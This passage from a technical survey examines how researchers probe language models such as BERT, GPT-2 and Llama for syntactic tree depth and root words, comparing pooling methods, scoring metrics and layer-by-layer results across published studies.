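The sum runs over the training sentences s, and α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. An error of two levels adds four times as much to the sum as an error of one. But linear regression requires a simpler arrangement of the vectors, in which depth increases steadily along one direction. A classifier can also detect other arrangements, such as one where the sentences of depth 8 form a separate cluster off to the side.

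Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023), in *Wave to Syntax*, used ridge regression to predict tree depth from the vectors of speech models, which receive sound rather than text. One of these models, Wav2vec2, was trained to identify hidden stretches of sound in audiobook recordings. Shen and colleagues took about 24,600 audiobook utterances and 27,500 spoken image captions, averaged each model's vectors over time, and ran a parser on the written text to get the depth labels. They trained the regression on three quarters of the utterances and tested it on the rest. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average depth.

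They measured how well depth could be predicted without the speech models, rather than selecting utterances to separate length from depth. One control used the number of words in the utterance, and the other used a bag of words, which lists the words but not their order. A speech model has to predict depth better than both controls before its score is evidence of more than length and vocabulary.

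The speech vectors outperformed the bag of words only in the middle layers, and only after Shen and colleagues added the word count to the vectors. They conclude that speech models encode syntax to a moderate degree, and that most of what the models encode is tied to particular words. BERT, which they included as a reference, encoded depth more strongly in every layer. Further training on speech recognition raised the speech models' scores, perhaps because writing out well-formed sentences requires more knowledge of syntax than reconstructing sound does.

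A vector computed from sound may estimate tree depth better than a bag of words because it can reflect pauses and changes in pitch, which speakers tend to produce at phrase boundaries and which a list of words omits. The improvement therefore need not come from abstract syntax.

The controls matter because an earlier study by Singla and colleagues, which also tested for tree depth, found that speech models encode most linguistic features more strongly than BERT does. Shen and colleagues consider that implausible. They suspect that the earlier study tested its probes on their own training data, in which case memorized examples would have inflated the scores.

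Sampling sentences to remove the correlation between length and tree depth protects every score on the benchmark, but the sentences are no longer typical of the language. Controls leave the sentences as they are, but the reader then has to look at the gap between the model's score and the control's rather than the model's score alone.

### What pooling keeps

Both studies had to combine many vectors into one, and the method affects what information can be recovered from the result. For example, suppose that one entry of each word vector in "The cat that the dog chased slept" equaled the word's depth in the dependency tree. From left to right, the values would be 2, 1, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 0.

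| Pooling method | Value of this entry | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1 | average word depth |
| Last token | 0 | depth of "slept" |
| Maximum | 4 | tree depth |

In this example, only the maximum preserves the tree depth. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) warns that a mean dilutes signals found in only a few tokens, because it weights every token equally. The deepest branch is often such a signal, since a single deeply embedded phrase can determine the depth of a 25-word sentence but contribute only a few of the 25 vectors in the average.

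The maximum has the opposite weakness, since one unusual token can determine the result. It also works on each entry separately, which is a problem when the information is spread over several entries. Suppose a word's depth is the sum of two entries, and two words have the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3). Both words have depth 3, but the pooled vector is (3, 3), which gives a depth of 6. Limisiewicz and Mareček found that BERT's own axes aren't aligned with depth, so this problem is likely to arise in practice. Averaging avoids it but preserves only the average depth.

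A last-token vector contains information about tree depth only if the model has gathered it there. In a decoder, the last position is the only one that draws on the whole sentence, and the model uses it to predict what comes next. After a full stop, the exact depth of the finished sentence may help little with that prediction.

Conneau and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on TreeDepth. Taking the maximum instead of the last vector raised the BiLSTM's TreeDepth score by almost 18 points without training and by 4 to 11 points with training. The untrained comparison is cleaner because the trained encoders could adapt to their pooling method during training. The last vector did better on only one of the ten tasks, sentence length.

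For current decoders, researchers have mostly compared pooling methods on properties other than tree depth, and no method is best in every case. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which deals with statements about companies' environmental, social and governance practices, the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum worked best for the other two. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Averaging the last five or ten tokens was often as good as using the last one on one dataset and often worse on the other. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for syntax in the last six tokens of each sentence, either averaged or joined end to end. In an informal trial, the last token alone showed similar patterns but a weaker signal.

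*PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling methods for decoders. One weights tokens by the attention they receive, and another averages only the tokens that a dependency parser identifies as subject, verb or object. The second method would be a poor choice for testing syntax, since the vector given to the probe would already contain information from the parser's analysis.

### Taking the largest word depth

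The largest word depth that the depth probe predicts can serve as the tree depth, which avoids pooling vectors. In the invented predictions that gave the right root for the example sentence, the largest value was 3.6, for the second "the". This rounds to 4, the correct depth.

Max pooling first takes the maximum of each entry, and the classifier then has to estimate the depth from those maxima. A depth probe first computes the depth of each word and then takes the maximum of those depths, which avoids the problem with (3, 0) and (0, 3). The depth probe also gets more training data from each sentence, because a 20-word sentence provides 20 word depths, while a sentence-level probe gets a single label.

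But taking the maximum of the estimated word depths tends to overestimate the tree's depth, because the errors don't average out. Suppose two words both have a true depth of 4, and the probe's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 3.5 or 4.5. Each estimate is right on average, yet the larger of the two is 4.5 in three cases out of four, so the estimated tree depth averages 4.25. This bias grows with the number of words near the bottom of the tree.

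Errors are also likely to be largest for the deepest words. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes become less accurate as syntactic depth increases. At a depth of 10, their probe did about as well as using the model's raw vectors without the trained transformation. A mistake on a deep word has little effect on a probe's average error over a sentence, but the deepest word determines the tree's depth. If the probe tends to place very deep words too close to the root, the largest estimate will be too small in the sentences with the deepest trees. This would work against the upward bias but would not reliably cancel it.

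Results from this method aren't comparable to TreeDepth scores, because depth probes are usually trained to estimate the depth of a dependency tree, while TreeDepth uses constituency trees.

### Scores for newer models

The benchmark is still in use. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2026) reports TreeDepth scores for several kinds of sentence vector, all using the same small neural network as the classifier. GloVe is a set of word vectors that ignore context. SBERT and SimCSE are transformers trained further to produce sentence vectors that reflect meaning.

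| Sentence vector | TreeDepth accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimCSE | 28.9% |
| SBERT | 29.9% |
| GloVe, mean over words | 34.8% |
| Llama, mean over words | 39.9% |
| RoBERTa, mean over words | 42.9% |
| SBERT-WK, built from BERT's vectors without further training | 45.4% |

Llama's vectors scored only five points above those of GloVe, which contain no information about word order, and three points below those of the much smaller RoBERTa. Llama did better than RoBERTa at naming the phrases at the top of the tree (82.2% against 75.0%), so its lower score on depth doesn't show that it encodes less syntax in general. It may have scored lower on depth because it is a decoder. Its vectors for early words can't reflect how the sentence continues, and the mean gives them the same weight as the later ones.

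All the transformer scores in the table are below the 46.2% that the untrained BiLSTM-max reached in 2018. The two studies' classifiers were not identical, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap, since averaged context-free vectors reached similar scores in both, 34.8% and 37.1%. Pooling is a more likely cause, because SBERT-WK, which combines BERT's vectors more elaborately than by averaging, came closest to the untrained network's score.

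The two models trained to represent sentence meaning did worse than plain GloVe. The SimCSE model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 14 points below RoBERTa's own averaged vectors. As with the 2018 inference encoder, this training seems to make the depth of a sentence's tree harder to recover from the model's vectors.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's own method scored higher, and its score varied little with the choice of word vectors, from 47.8% with GloVe to 49.3% with Llama. The method parses the sentence and then combines the word vectors step by step, following the constituency tree from the words up to the top. Because the parser supplies the structure that the task is meant to test, these scores don't measure what RoBERTa or Llama encode.

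Although the vector is built along the tree, it reveals the tree's depth less than half the time. This is partly because the method first converts the tree into one with two branches at every node, which adds levels. The method also uses a different parser from the one that produced the labels, and the two will sometimes produce different trees.

RoBERTa's TreeDepth score varies with the test set-up. Teo and Nguyen (2025), in *MoLEx*, ran TreeDepth on each of the 12 layers of RoBERTa-base and got between 27.0% and 32.0%. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher got 42.9% from a RoBERTa model with vectors of the same size. The choice of layer can't explain the gap, because even the best layer in Teo and Nguyen's test scored more than ten points lower. The gap must come from how the two studies built their sentence vectors or trained their classifiers. Because a TreeDepth score depends on the pooling method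 and the probe as well as the model, ranking models across papers by this score would be a mistake.

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) applied linear probes to last-token vectors from two families of decoders, OPT and Pythia, testing models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used five of the ten tasks in the same collection, but not TreeDepth, so their results don't show how well a decoder's last-token vector preserves tree depth.

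*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) includes tree depth and extends the task to French and Chinese. The study averages each model's vectors over all tokens and trains a small neural network on the result. Its French and Chinese sentences are translations of the English ones, and their labels were recomputed because a translation can differ from the original in length and tree structure. Conneau and colleagues balanced length against depth only for the English sentences. That balance isn't guaranteed to hold in translation, so a French or Chinese version of the test needs its own check that a classifier can't succeed by counting words.

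## Why the root is scored by accuracy and depth by closeness

A sentence has only one root, so researchers score root identification by accuracy, the share of sentences in which the probe picks the correct word. Depth is a number, so a wrong guess can still be close. If a tree has a depth of 5, accuracy counts guesses of 6 and 12 as equally wrong, even though 6 is much closer. Studies that predict depth as a number therefore usually report how close the predictions are. Closeness can mean a small average error or a ranking of trees by depth that is similar to the true one, and a probe that does better than another on one of these measures can do worse on the other.

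### The measures and a worked comparison

Suppose a probe predicts the tree depths of N sentences. Call the correct depths y and the predictions p, with averages ȳ and p̄.

```
accuracy             = (number of sentences with pᵢ = yᵢ) / N

mean absolute error  = (1/N) · Σᵢ |pᵢ − yᵢ|

Pearson correlation  = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Spearman correlation = Pearson correlation of the ranks
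                     = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ (rank pᵢ − rank yᵢ)² / (N(N² − 1)),  without ties

SDR for distances    = (word pairs with the exact distance) / (all word pairs)
```

The same distance ratio (SDR) comes from scoring the distances between words. Tree depth has one value per sentence instead of one per word pair, so SDR becomes the share of sentences with exactly the right depth, which is accuracy.

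Take four sentences with correct depths of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and three sets of predictions:

| Predictions | Accuracy, SDR | Mean absolute error | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one too high: 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One far too high: 5, 6, 7, 12 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Two swapped: 5, 6, 8, 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The predictions with a single large mistake have the highest accuracy, while those with two depths swapped have the lowest mean absolute error but also the lowest correlations of the three.

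Accuracy is zero when every predicted depth is one level too high, even though subtracting 1 would correct them all. In a four-word sentence, mean absolute error is 1 whether all four depths are off by one level or one depth is off by four and the rest are correct. Mean squared error, which Li and colleagues use for word depths, is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

The Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, so predicted depths of 50, 60, 70 and 80 would also score 1. The Pearson correlation also stays at 1 when all predictions shift or stretch together, but uneven gaps lower it, and the prediction of 12 brings it down to 0.91. R², which Shen and colleagues used for their speech models, changes when the predictions shift. It is 0.2 for the shifted predictions, −2.2 for those with one large error and 0.6 for those with two depths swapped. A negative value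 means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the average depth.

### The case for and against Spearman correlation

Comparing rankings is useful when the exact depths depend on a convention, such as whether the count starts at 0 or 1. A probe that learned one convention perfectly would have an accuracy of 0 under the other, but its Spearman correlation would still be 1. Correlation also shows when a probe has learned only the typical depth. If nearly all trees in a collection have a depth of 4, 5 or 6, a probe that always predicts 5 has a small mean error, but its correlation with the correct depths is undefined because constant predictions can't be ranked.

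Hewitt and Manning point out that taking the square root of every predicted distance would not change any of their scores, because the distances would stay in the same order. This is also true of depths, since the word with the smallest predicted depth would still have the smallest one after the square root. The training loss penalizes any error in the predicted depths and distances, but none of the four scores they report measures whether the predictions are exact. Doubling every predicted depth, for example, would not change their results. Showing that squared length equals depth, rather than merely increasing with it, also requires an error measure.

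Ties in depth can keep a word-depth correlation below 1 even when a probe puts no word above one that should be higher. In "The cat that the dog chased slept", two words have depth 2 and two have depth 3, but a probe almost never predicts exactly equal values, so it ranks words of equal depth differently. Without exact ties, the maximum correlation for this sentence is 0.98, which is the correlation for the invented predictions with the right root.

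La Malfa and colleagues question Spearman correlation as a measure of whether a model's parse is stable. They compare two different trees for the same four-word sentence and find that the distances between words still correlate at 0.65. They argue that a model shouldn't be called robust if a small edit to a sentence moves it from one tree to the other, but the coefficient doesn't reflect how different the trees are.

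This example is weaker than it looks, because 0.65 is not a good score in this field. Even the distances that Hewitt and Manning predicted from an untrained recurrent layer had an average correlation of 0.73 with the correct ones. For such short sentences, the correlation also depends heavily on which distances are included. For example, if the last word in a chain of four is moved to hang from the second, one of the three edges changes. The old and new distances correlate at 0.42 over the six pairs of different words, but at 0.78 over the full four-by-four table, which includes each word's distance of zero to itself.

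The other argument comes from experiments in which La Malfa and colleagues replaced words in a sentence. The predicted distances all shifted towards negative values, but their correlation with the original distances stayed high. The shift varied from word to word, so adding a constant could not restore the tree. This is better evidence against relying on Spearman alone, because the failure actually happened and barely affected the correlation.

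Both arguments concern distances within one sentence. A tree has only one depth, so a Spearman correlation for tree depth has to compare different sentences, and the two-tree example has no direct counterpart there. The problem of shifts still applies, because a probe whose predictions all drop by two levels after an edit becomes less accurate without any change in its correlation.

### Exact matches and near misses

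La Malfa and colleagues report accuracy for the root. For tree depth, they report SDR and Spearman correlation, to avoid penalizing a model too heavily for getting the depth slightly wrong. SDR doesn't serve that purpose, because they define it as a count of correct values. They label the depth score "SDR" in their charts and "Acc." in their tables, which is consistent with the two being the same number. Only the Spearman correlation can therefore give credit for a near miss, and they later criticize that measure.

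Mean absolute error would have matched their aim better. So would accuracy with a tolerance, which counts a prediction as correct if it is at most one level off. In the worked comparison, accuracy with this tolerance is 1 when every prediction is one too high, 0.75 when there is one large error, and 1 when two depths are swapped.

Exact-match scoring also requires a rule for rounding predictions, because an output of 4.8 doesn't match any depth until it is rounded. Neither the paper nor the guide that accompanies the released code describes this step. Without that detail, the safest reading of the depth score is exact-match accuracy, and anyone who wants to compare new results with it should first check the scoring code.

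Rounding word depths can also produce values that don't belong to any tree. Li and colleagues, who count the root as depth 1, give two conditions for a valid set of depths. Exactly one word has depth 1, and if the sentence has more than one word, at least one has depth 2. When the depths are sorted in ascending order, each one equals the previous depth or exceeds it by 1. In one of their examples, the predictions are 0.8, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.5. Rounding each one separately puts the last word at depth 4 or 5 but no word at depth 3, which is impossible. The closest valid list is 1, 2, 2, 3, 4.

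Li and colleagues use these conditions to score predictions without annotated trees, by measuring the squared error between the predicted depths and the nearest valid list. This error can't be larger than the error against the correct depths, because the correct depths are also a valid list. But it can be zero for a completely wrong parse, as long as some tree has the predicted depths.

### Conventions that change the numbers

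Hewitt and Manning ignore punctuation when they score the root and the edges of the tree, as is standard in parsing research. This can raise root accuracy but never lower it, as long as the correct root is never a punctuation mark, because it removes only wrong answers. For example, if a probe gives the full stop the smallest depth and the main verb the next smallest, its answer counts as correct only because the full stop is ignored.

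Hewitt and Manning compute a correlation for each sentence, average the correlations among sentences of the same length, and then average over the lengths from 5 to 50 words. They chose this range to leave out simple short sentences and very long ones that are rare in the test data. Every length counts equally, however many sentences it has. This keeps the most common lengths from dominating the score, but a few long sentences can change it noticeably. For example, if 100 sentences of 20 words each have a correlation of 0.9 and two sentences of 50 words each have a correlation of 0.7, the average over sentences is almost 0.9, but the average over lengths is 0.8. Hewitt and Manning describe this procedure only for the correlations, so the root accuracy in the same table weights sentences differently.

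Chance affects root accuracy more than many tables show. A random guess is right 14% of the time for a seven-word sentence, 5% for 20 words and 2% for 50, so the same root accuracy is more impressive on long sentences. The average length isn't enough to calculate the chance level for a set of sentences, because short sentences raise it disproportionately. For one sentence of 5 words and one of 50, random guessing is right 11% of the time on average, whereas the average length of 27.5 words would give 3.6%. Always choosing the first word was right for 2.9% of the sentences in Hewitt and Manning's test, which is worse than random guessing would do on any sentence of up to 34 words.

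For tree depth, the equivalent baseline is always choosing the most common depth. In an ordinary collection where 40% of the sentences have a depth of 4, this is right 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% if TreeDepth's eight classes were perfectly balanced. An accuracy of 45% would therefore be only slightly better than the baseline in the ordinary collection, but much better on balanced data. Balancing the classes also increases the average error of a constant guess. With equal numbers of sentences at each depth from 5 to 12, the best constant guess is off by two levels on average. It would be closer in a collection where most depths lie near the middle of that range.

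Limiting sentence length can change the correct answers as well as the chance level. La Malfa and colleagues cut sentences after 20 words, and pad shorter ones, because the table of distances between words grows with the square of the sentence length. If a cut removes the main verb or the deepest phrase, the original root or depth may no longer fit the remaining words. Root and depth scores on shortened sentences therefore depend on how researchers handle the labels in these cases.

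Even a carefully defined average doesn't show which sentences a probe gets wrong. Diego-Simón and colleagues object that researchers usually evaluate structural probes on an indiscriminate set of sentences, so the scores don't reveal which properties of a sentence affect the result. Reporting root accuracy and depth error separately for each sentence length would at least show whether a probe does well only on short sentences.

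### How the score can decide which probe looks better

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compare the distance probe with a simple parser. Both predict the distance between two words with a single matrix of the same size, so neither is more powerful than the other. They differ only in the loss. The distance probe learns to match the correct distance for every pair of words, while the parser learns to make the correct tree the one with the smallest total distance:

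```
parser loss = total predicted distance over the edges of the correct tree
            − total predicted distance over the edges of the minimum spanning tree
```

The loss is zero when the correct tree is also the minimum spanning tree, however inaccurate the other distances are. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that the parser can achieve this by marking each pair of words as "near" or "far". In a chain of ten words, it could assign a distance of 1 to the nine pairs of neighbours and 2 to all other pairs. The minimum spanning tree would be correct, but the Spearman correlation over the 45 pairs would be only 0.70, because the true distances run from 1 to 9.

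They trained both on the final layer of multilingual BERT, using UD treebanks in nine languages. The parser had a higher UUAS, the share of correct edges, in seven of the nine, and led by 11.1 percentage points in English. The distance probe had a higher Spearman correlation of distances in all nine. They then converted each set of predictions into a tree, measured the distances within that tree, and computed the correlation again. The average difference between the two methods shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. Most of the distance probe's advantage had therefore come from how the parser expressed its predictions, not from the parser's trees being worse.

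Hall Maudslay and colleagues consider it unsurprising that each method did best on the measure closest to its training goal. They tentatively recommend UUAS because parsing researchers know it well and because it seems easier to get distances from a good tree than to build a good tree from distances. They argue that anyone who proposes a new measure has to show why it is worthwhile. One of their reviewers objected that a probe trained to build trees cannot show whether the vectors already contained them. They reply that the distance probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances.

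Their recommendation makes sense if the question is how much of the tree a simple method can recover. Hewitt and Manning wanted to test the stricter hypothesis that the vectors encode the distance between every pair of words. A near-or-far solution doesn't satisfy that hypothesis even when it gives a perfect tree, and therefore a perfect UUAS, so the correlation is the more relevant score for their purpose.

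Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested only the distance probe, but the same conflict can arise between root accuracy and depth correlation. Suppose a classifier marks the root as 0 and every other word as 1. In "The cat that the dog chased slept", it gets the root right, but its Spearman correlation with the correct word depths is only 0.62. A depth probe whose only error is to place "chased" a tenth of a level above "slept" gets the root wrong, but its correlation is 0.84.

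### Near misses at the root

Root accuracy also treats all wrong words alike. In the same sentence, "cat" is a direct dependent of the root and the second "the" is the word furthest from it, but choosing either one scores 0.

A tree-distance score would count the edges between the chosen word and the correct root. This distance equals the chosen word's depth, so the score would require no extra annotation. The error would be 0 for "slept", 1 for "cat", 2 for "chased" and 4 for the second "the". Choosing a word at random would give an average error of about 2.1 in this sentence, which provides a baseline.

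With some methods of building a tree, this number measures how many errors a wrong root causes. *Sort by Structure* (2022) first links the words without directions, then points every link away from the word with the highest root probability. If the links are correct, a wrong root reverses exactly the links on the path between it and the correct root. Choosing "cat" reverses one link, and choosing the second "the" reverses four.

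A tree-distance score would also reduce the penalty for some disagreements between annotation schemes. Under UD, choosing "is" instead of "wreck" in "He is a wreck" would be an error of only 1, as would choosing a later verb instead of the first in a series of coordinated verbs.

But a word can be close to the root in the tree without being a plausible candidate. If the example ended in "slept quietly", "quietly" would have depth 1 and "chased" would still have depth 2. A tree-distance score would treat "quietly" as the better answer, although "chased" is at least a verb with its own subject. The rank of the correct root instead measures how close the probe came to choosing it. If a probe predicts depths of 0.7 for "chased" and 0.8 for "slept" in the original sentence, the correct root ranks second out of seven words, which is a near miss even though the chosen word is two edges away in the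 tree.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues recorded the grammatical relation of each wrongly chosen word, which is more useful for identifying the kind of mistake a probe makes than accuracy or tree distance. They found confusions between the root and verbs in other clauses, which neither score would distinguish from a preference for any other word at the same depth.

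## How results change from layer to layer

Papers usually report root and depth scores for a model's best layer. To find that layer, researchers train a separate probe on each layer's hidden states, using the same sentences, labels and training settings, and compare the probes on unseen sentences. This takes 12 probes for BERT-base, or 13 if they include layer 0, the embeddings that enter the first layer.

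### Reading a curve of scores

A transformer layer doesn't replace the vectors it receives. It adds to them in two steps:

```
after attention:     h′ = h + attention update
after feed-forward:  h″ = h′ + feed-forward update
```

The attention update brings in information from other positions, while the feed-forward update depends only on the word's own vector. BERT rescales the vector after each update. Much of the old vector remains after both updates, so a probe can usually recover from layer 7 what it could recover from layer 6, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores.

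The exact position of a peak is uncertain. Vigneaux and colleagues trained distance probes on GPT-2 after each of the two steps in a layer, using both raw vectors and vectors rescaled to a standard size. The highest UUAS, the share of correct tree edges, was 77.55% with the raw vectors and 77.41% with the rescaled ones, but the best position was half a layer earlier for the rescaled vectors. The researchers trained only one probe per position, so their results don't show how far the peak would move if they repeated the training.

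The best layer also depends on the score. Root accuracy depends on one word per sentence, whereas UUAS counts every edge, and many edges join neighbouring words such as an article and its noun. Vigneaux and colleagues found that later layers recover links between distant words better, so a layer could gain on the long links around the main verb while losing some of the short ones. In BERT-large, Hewitt and Manning found the highest UUAS at layer 15 and the highest root accuracy at layer 16. TreeDepth is harder to compare because its probe reads a single sentence vector, and information about the tree may reach that vector at a later layer than the word vectors.

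Results by layer may also depend on the type of tree. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) discusses an earlier finding that probes for constituency and dependency structure draw on different layers of BERT. The difference between the two frameworks could explain this, but the probes also used different datasets and task designs.

To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide the layer number by the number of layers. A peak at layer 7 of 12 is 58% of the way through BERT-base, and a peak at layer 16 of 24 is 67% of the way through BERT-large, so the two peaks are closer in relative depth than in layer number. This comparison assumes that a model with more layers spreads the same work over all of them, which may not be true.

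### The early findings

The idea that probes do best on the middle layers dates from 2019. Hewitt and Manning found such peaks in BERT, and their probes also did best on the first of ELMo's two recurrent layers, which lies between the context-free embeddings and the final layer.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran TreeDepth and the nine other tasks from its collection on every layer of BERT-base. They represented each sentence by the vector of the marker that BERT places before the text, and repeated the tests on a copy of BERT with random weights. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on TreeDepth, naming the phrases at the top of the tree, and sorting sentences by length.

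| Layer | TreeDepth | TreeDepth, untrained BERT | Top phrases | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 63.6 | 93.9 |
| 2 | 40.6 | 29.3 | 71.3 | 95.9 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 29.3 | 71.5 | 96.2 |
| 4 | 39.4 | 28.6 | 71.3 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 28.8 | 81.3 | 92.0 |
| 6 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 83.3 | 88.4 |
| 7 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 28.9 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| 9 | 38.5 | 27.7 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
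| 10 | 38.1 | 28.2 | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| 11 | 36.3 | 28.4 | 80.3 | 73.9 |
| 12 | 34.7 | 27.8 | 76.5 | 69.5 |

Tree-depth scores were highest at layer 6 but varied by less than two points from layer 2 to layer 7. With 10,000 test sentences, each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the fall of more than six points between layers 6 and 12 is much too large to be chance. An untrained copy of BERT scored between 27.7% and 29.8% at every layer, so the rise and fall come from what BERT learned and not from the architecture alone.

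The scores for the top phrases jump by ten points between layers 4 and 5, where the TreeDepth score hardly changes, and peak at layer 7. The sentence-length score peaks at layer 3 and then falls by almost 27 points. The loss of length information probably explains little of the later fall in the TreeDepth score, since Conneau and colleagues chose the TreeDepth sentences so that length barely predicts depth.

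Even the best TreeDepth score is modest. Conneau and colleagues got 37.1% by averaging word vectors that contain no context, more than BERT's marker achieved at layers 1, 11 and 12. The marker is a demanding choice because its vector is the same for every sentence before the first layer, and everything it contains about the tree has to arrive through attention. The TreeDepth curve therefore reflects how much of this information has reached the marker. BERT's vectors for the words may contain it earlier or keep it longer.

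Jawahar and colleagues also tested this without training a probe on depth. They approximated the marker's vector by a sum over the words of the sentence, tagged each word with its position, and compared several ways of defining position. Up to layer 4, counting words from the left or the right gave the closest match. From layer 5 onwards, the word's place in a constituency tree gave the closest match, and randomly built trees fitted worse at all of these layers. This suggests that tree structure starts to matter more than word order around the layer where the score for the top phrases jumps.

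For long-distance relations, the best layers were slightly later. Jawahar and colleagues masked a verb and trained a classifier to predict from its vector whether it should be singular or plural. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, accuracy was already 90.9% at layer 1 and peaked at 95.7% at layer 8. With four nouns of the opposite number in between, it rose from 20.0% at layer 1 to only 48.9% at layer 9. Since there were only two possible answers, 20% accuracy means the classifier usually predicted the number of the wrong nouns. The main verb of a complex sentence can be just as far from its subject, so root accuracy may also depend on later layers in such sentences. Jawahar and colleagues didn't measure root accuracy, and when they drew a dependency tree from layer 2's attention pattern, they supplied the correct root themselves.

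Jawahar and colleagues summarize their results as a hierarchy, with surface features in the earlier layers, syntax in the middle and meaning in the later layers. Their figures follow this order less neatly. For example, they class the subject's number (singular or plural) as a semantic feature, but it was easiest to read at layer 6, as was tree depth.

Later studies mostly agree that syntactic information is easiest to read from the middle layers. This was the most common finding among the 56 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed. According to their review, these studies usually describe the information as stronger in the middle layers but not confined to them, and researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" somewhat subjectively. They favour describing the changes across layers as gradual and overlapping rather than as a strict pipeline of separate stages.

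The 56 studies cover many kinds of syntactic information, and so much of the literature uses BERT that a good number of them probably examined the same network. They are therefore not 56 independent confirmations of a peak for root or depth.

### When each part of the tree appears

A single score per layer doesn't show which parts of the tree a probe recovers there. *Derivational Probing* (Someya et al., 2025) separately scores the links between the root verb and its direct dependents, and the links inside phrases such as the subject or the object. In "The concert caused a major stir", the first kind links "caused" to "concert" and "stir", and the second links "The" to "concert", and "a" and "major" to "stir".

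They parsed Wikipedia text automatically and sampled 50,000 sentences, 40,000 of them for training. For each layer, they combined the vectors of that layer and all earlier ones into a weighted average, with weights learned in training, and trained a distance probe on the result. They then built the full tree and computed UUAS for each part. Finally, they calculated an "expected layer", a measure that Tenney and colleagues had introduced in 2019. If S(l) is the score at layer l, the gain at that layer is S(l) − S(l−1), and:

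```
expected layer = Σ (l × gain at layer l) / Σ (gain at layer l)
```

Here is an invented example for a model with four layers:

| Links | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside phrases | 50% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 1.6 |
| Root verb and dependents | 50% | 55% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 2.8 |

Both parts start at 50% and end at 90%, but the links inside phrases make most of their gains earlier. For these links, the calculation is (1 × 20 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 5) / 40 ≈ 1.6.

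The expected layer is an average, so the links don't necessarily appear suddenly at that layer. It also excludes links the probe can already find at layer 0. If the probe can find most links between articles and nouns from the embeddings alone, only the remaining links affect the result.

Someya and colleagues found that the links around the root verb had the highest expected layer in all four groups of sentences they studied, in both BERT-base and BERT-large. They call this a bottom-up derivation, because the probes can recover small phrases at earlier layers than the links that join them into a sentence. The overall UUAS levelled off around the middle layers and did not fall afterwards. They attribute this to averaging vectors across layers, which leaves the earlier layers' vectors available to every later probe.

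This suggests that contextual evidence for the root appears relatively late in the network. A probe can guess many roots at layer 0, since some words are often roots wherever they occur. But it can recognise the main verb by the phrases that depend on it only if the vectors reflect those links. If BERT's vectors follow the same order in more complex sentences, root accuracy should keep rising after accuracy on links inside phrases has levelled off.

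Someya and colleagues did not test this prediction, because UUAS doesn't depend on which word is the root. They also excluded sentences with relative clauses or clausal subjects, such as "The cat that the dog chased slept", where context is needed to tell whether "chased" or "slept" is the root. In the remaining sentences, the root is usually the only full verb, so part of speech is nearly enough to identify it.

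### The agreement experiment

Someya and colleagues also asked whether the timing of these links matters for what BERT predicts. They made 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". To score a sentence, they masked each word in turn and combined the probabilities that BERT gave the missing words. BERT-base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983.

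The links around the root verb appeared earlier in the pairs that BERT-base got wrong than in the pairs it got right, while for BERT-large they appeared later in the pairs it got wrong. In one pair that BERT-large got right, for example, the subject and verb moved close together around layer 5, but in one that it got wrong, this happened only around layer 12. Someya and colleagues conclude that there is a best time to form these links and that forming them too early or too late can cause errors.

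The evidence for this is thin. It rests on 16 errors for one model and 17 for the other, and the two models' errors point in opposite directions. The error bars come from training the probe five times, so they don't reflect the uncertainty from comparing so few sentences.

The illustrated failures don't fit the explanation well either. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural, so the correct verb would still be "avoid" even if BERT linked it to "architects". The same is true of BERT-large's example, "The senators behind the architects avoid spicy dishes". Something other than linking the verb to the wrong noun must have lowered the probability of these sentences. A stronger test would change the timing of the links and check whether the errors changed too.

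### Decoders and newer encoders

Someya and colleagues repeated the expected-layer analysis on two sizes of GPT-2, a decoder. This time, the links inside phrases and the links around the root verb had almost the same expected layer, a pattern they call parallel derivation. This may be because GPT-2 computes the vector for a subject before it has processed the verb, so it can't complete the subject phrase and then revise its vector using the rest of the sentence.

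To study whether probe scores predict grammatical performance, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained a distance probe on every layer of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models were 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 T5 encoder-decoders. UUAS typically peaked near the middle layers, and the best layer was in the first half for most of the models whose curves they show. Scores usually changed smoothly from layer to layer, but in the largest T5 model most layers scored low while layer 13 exceeded 70%.

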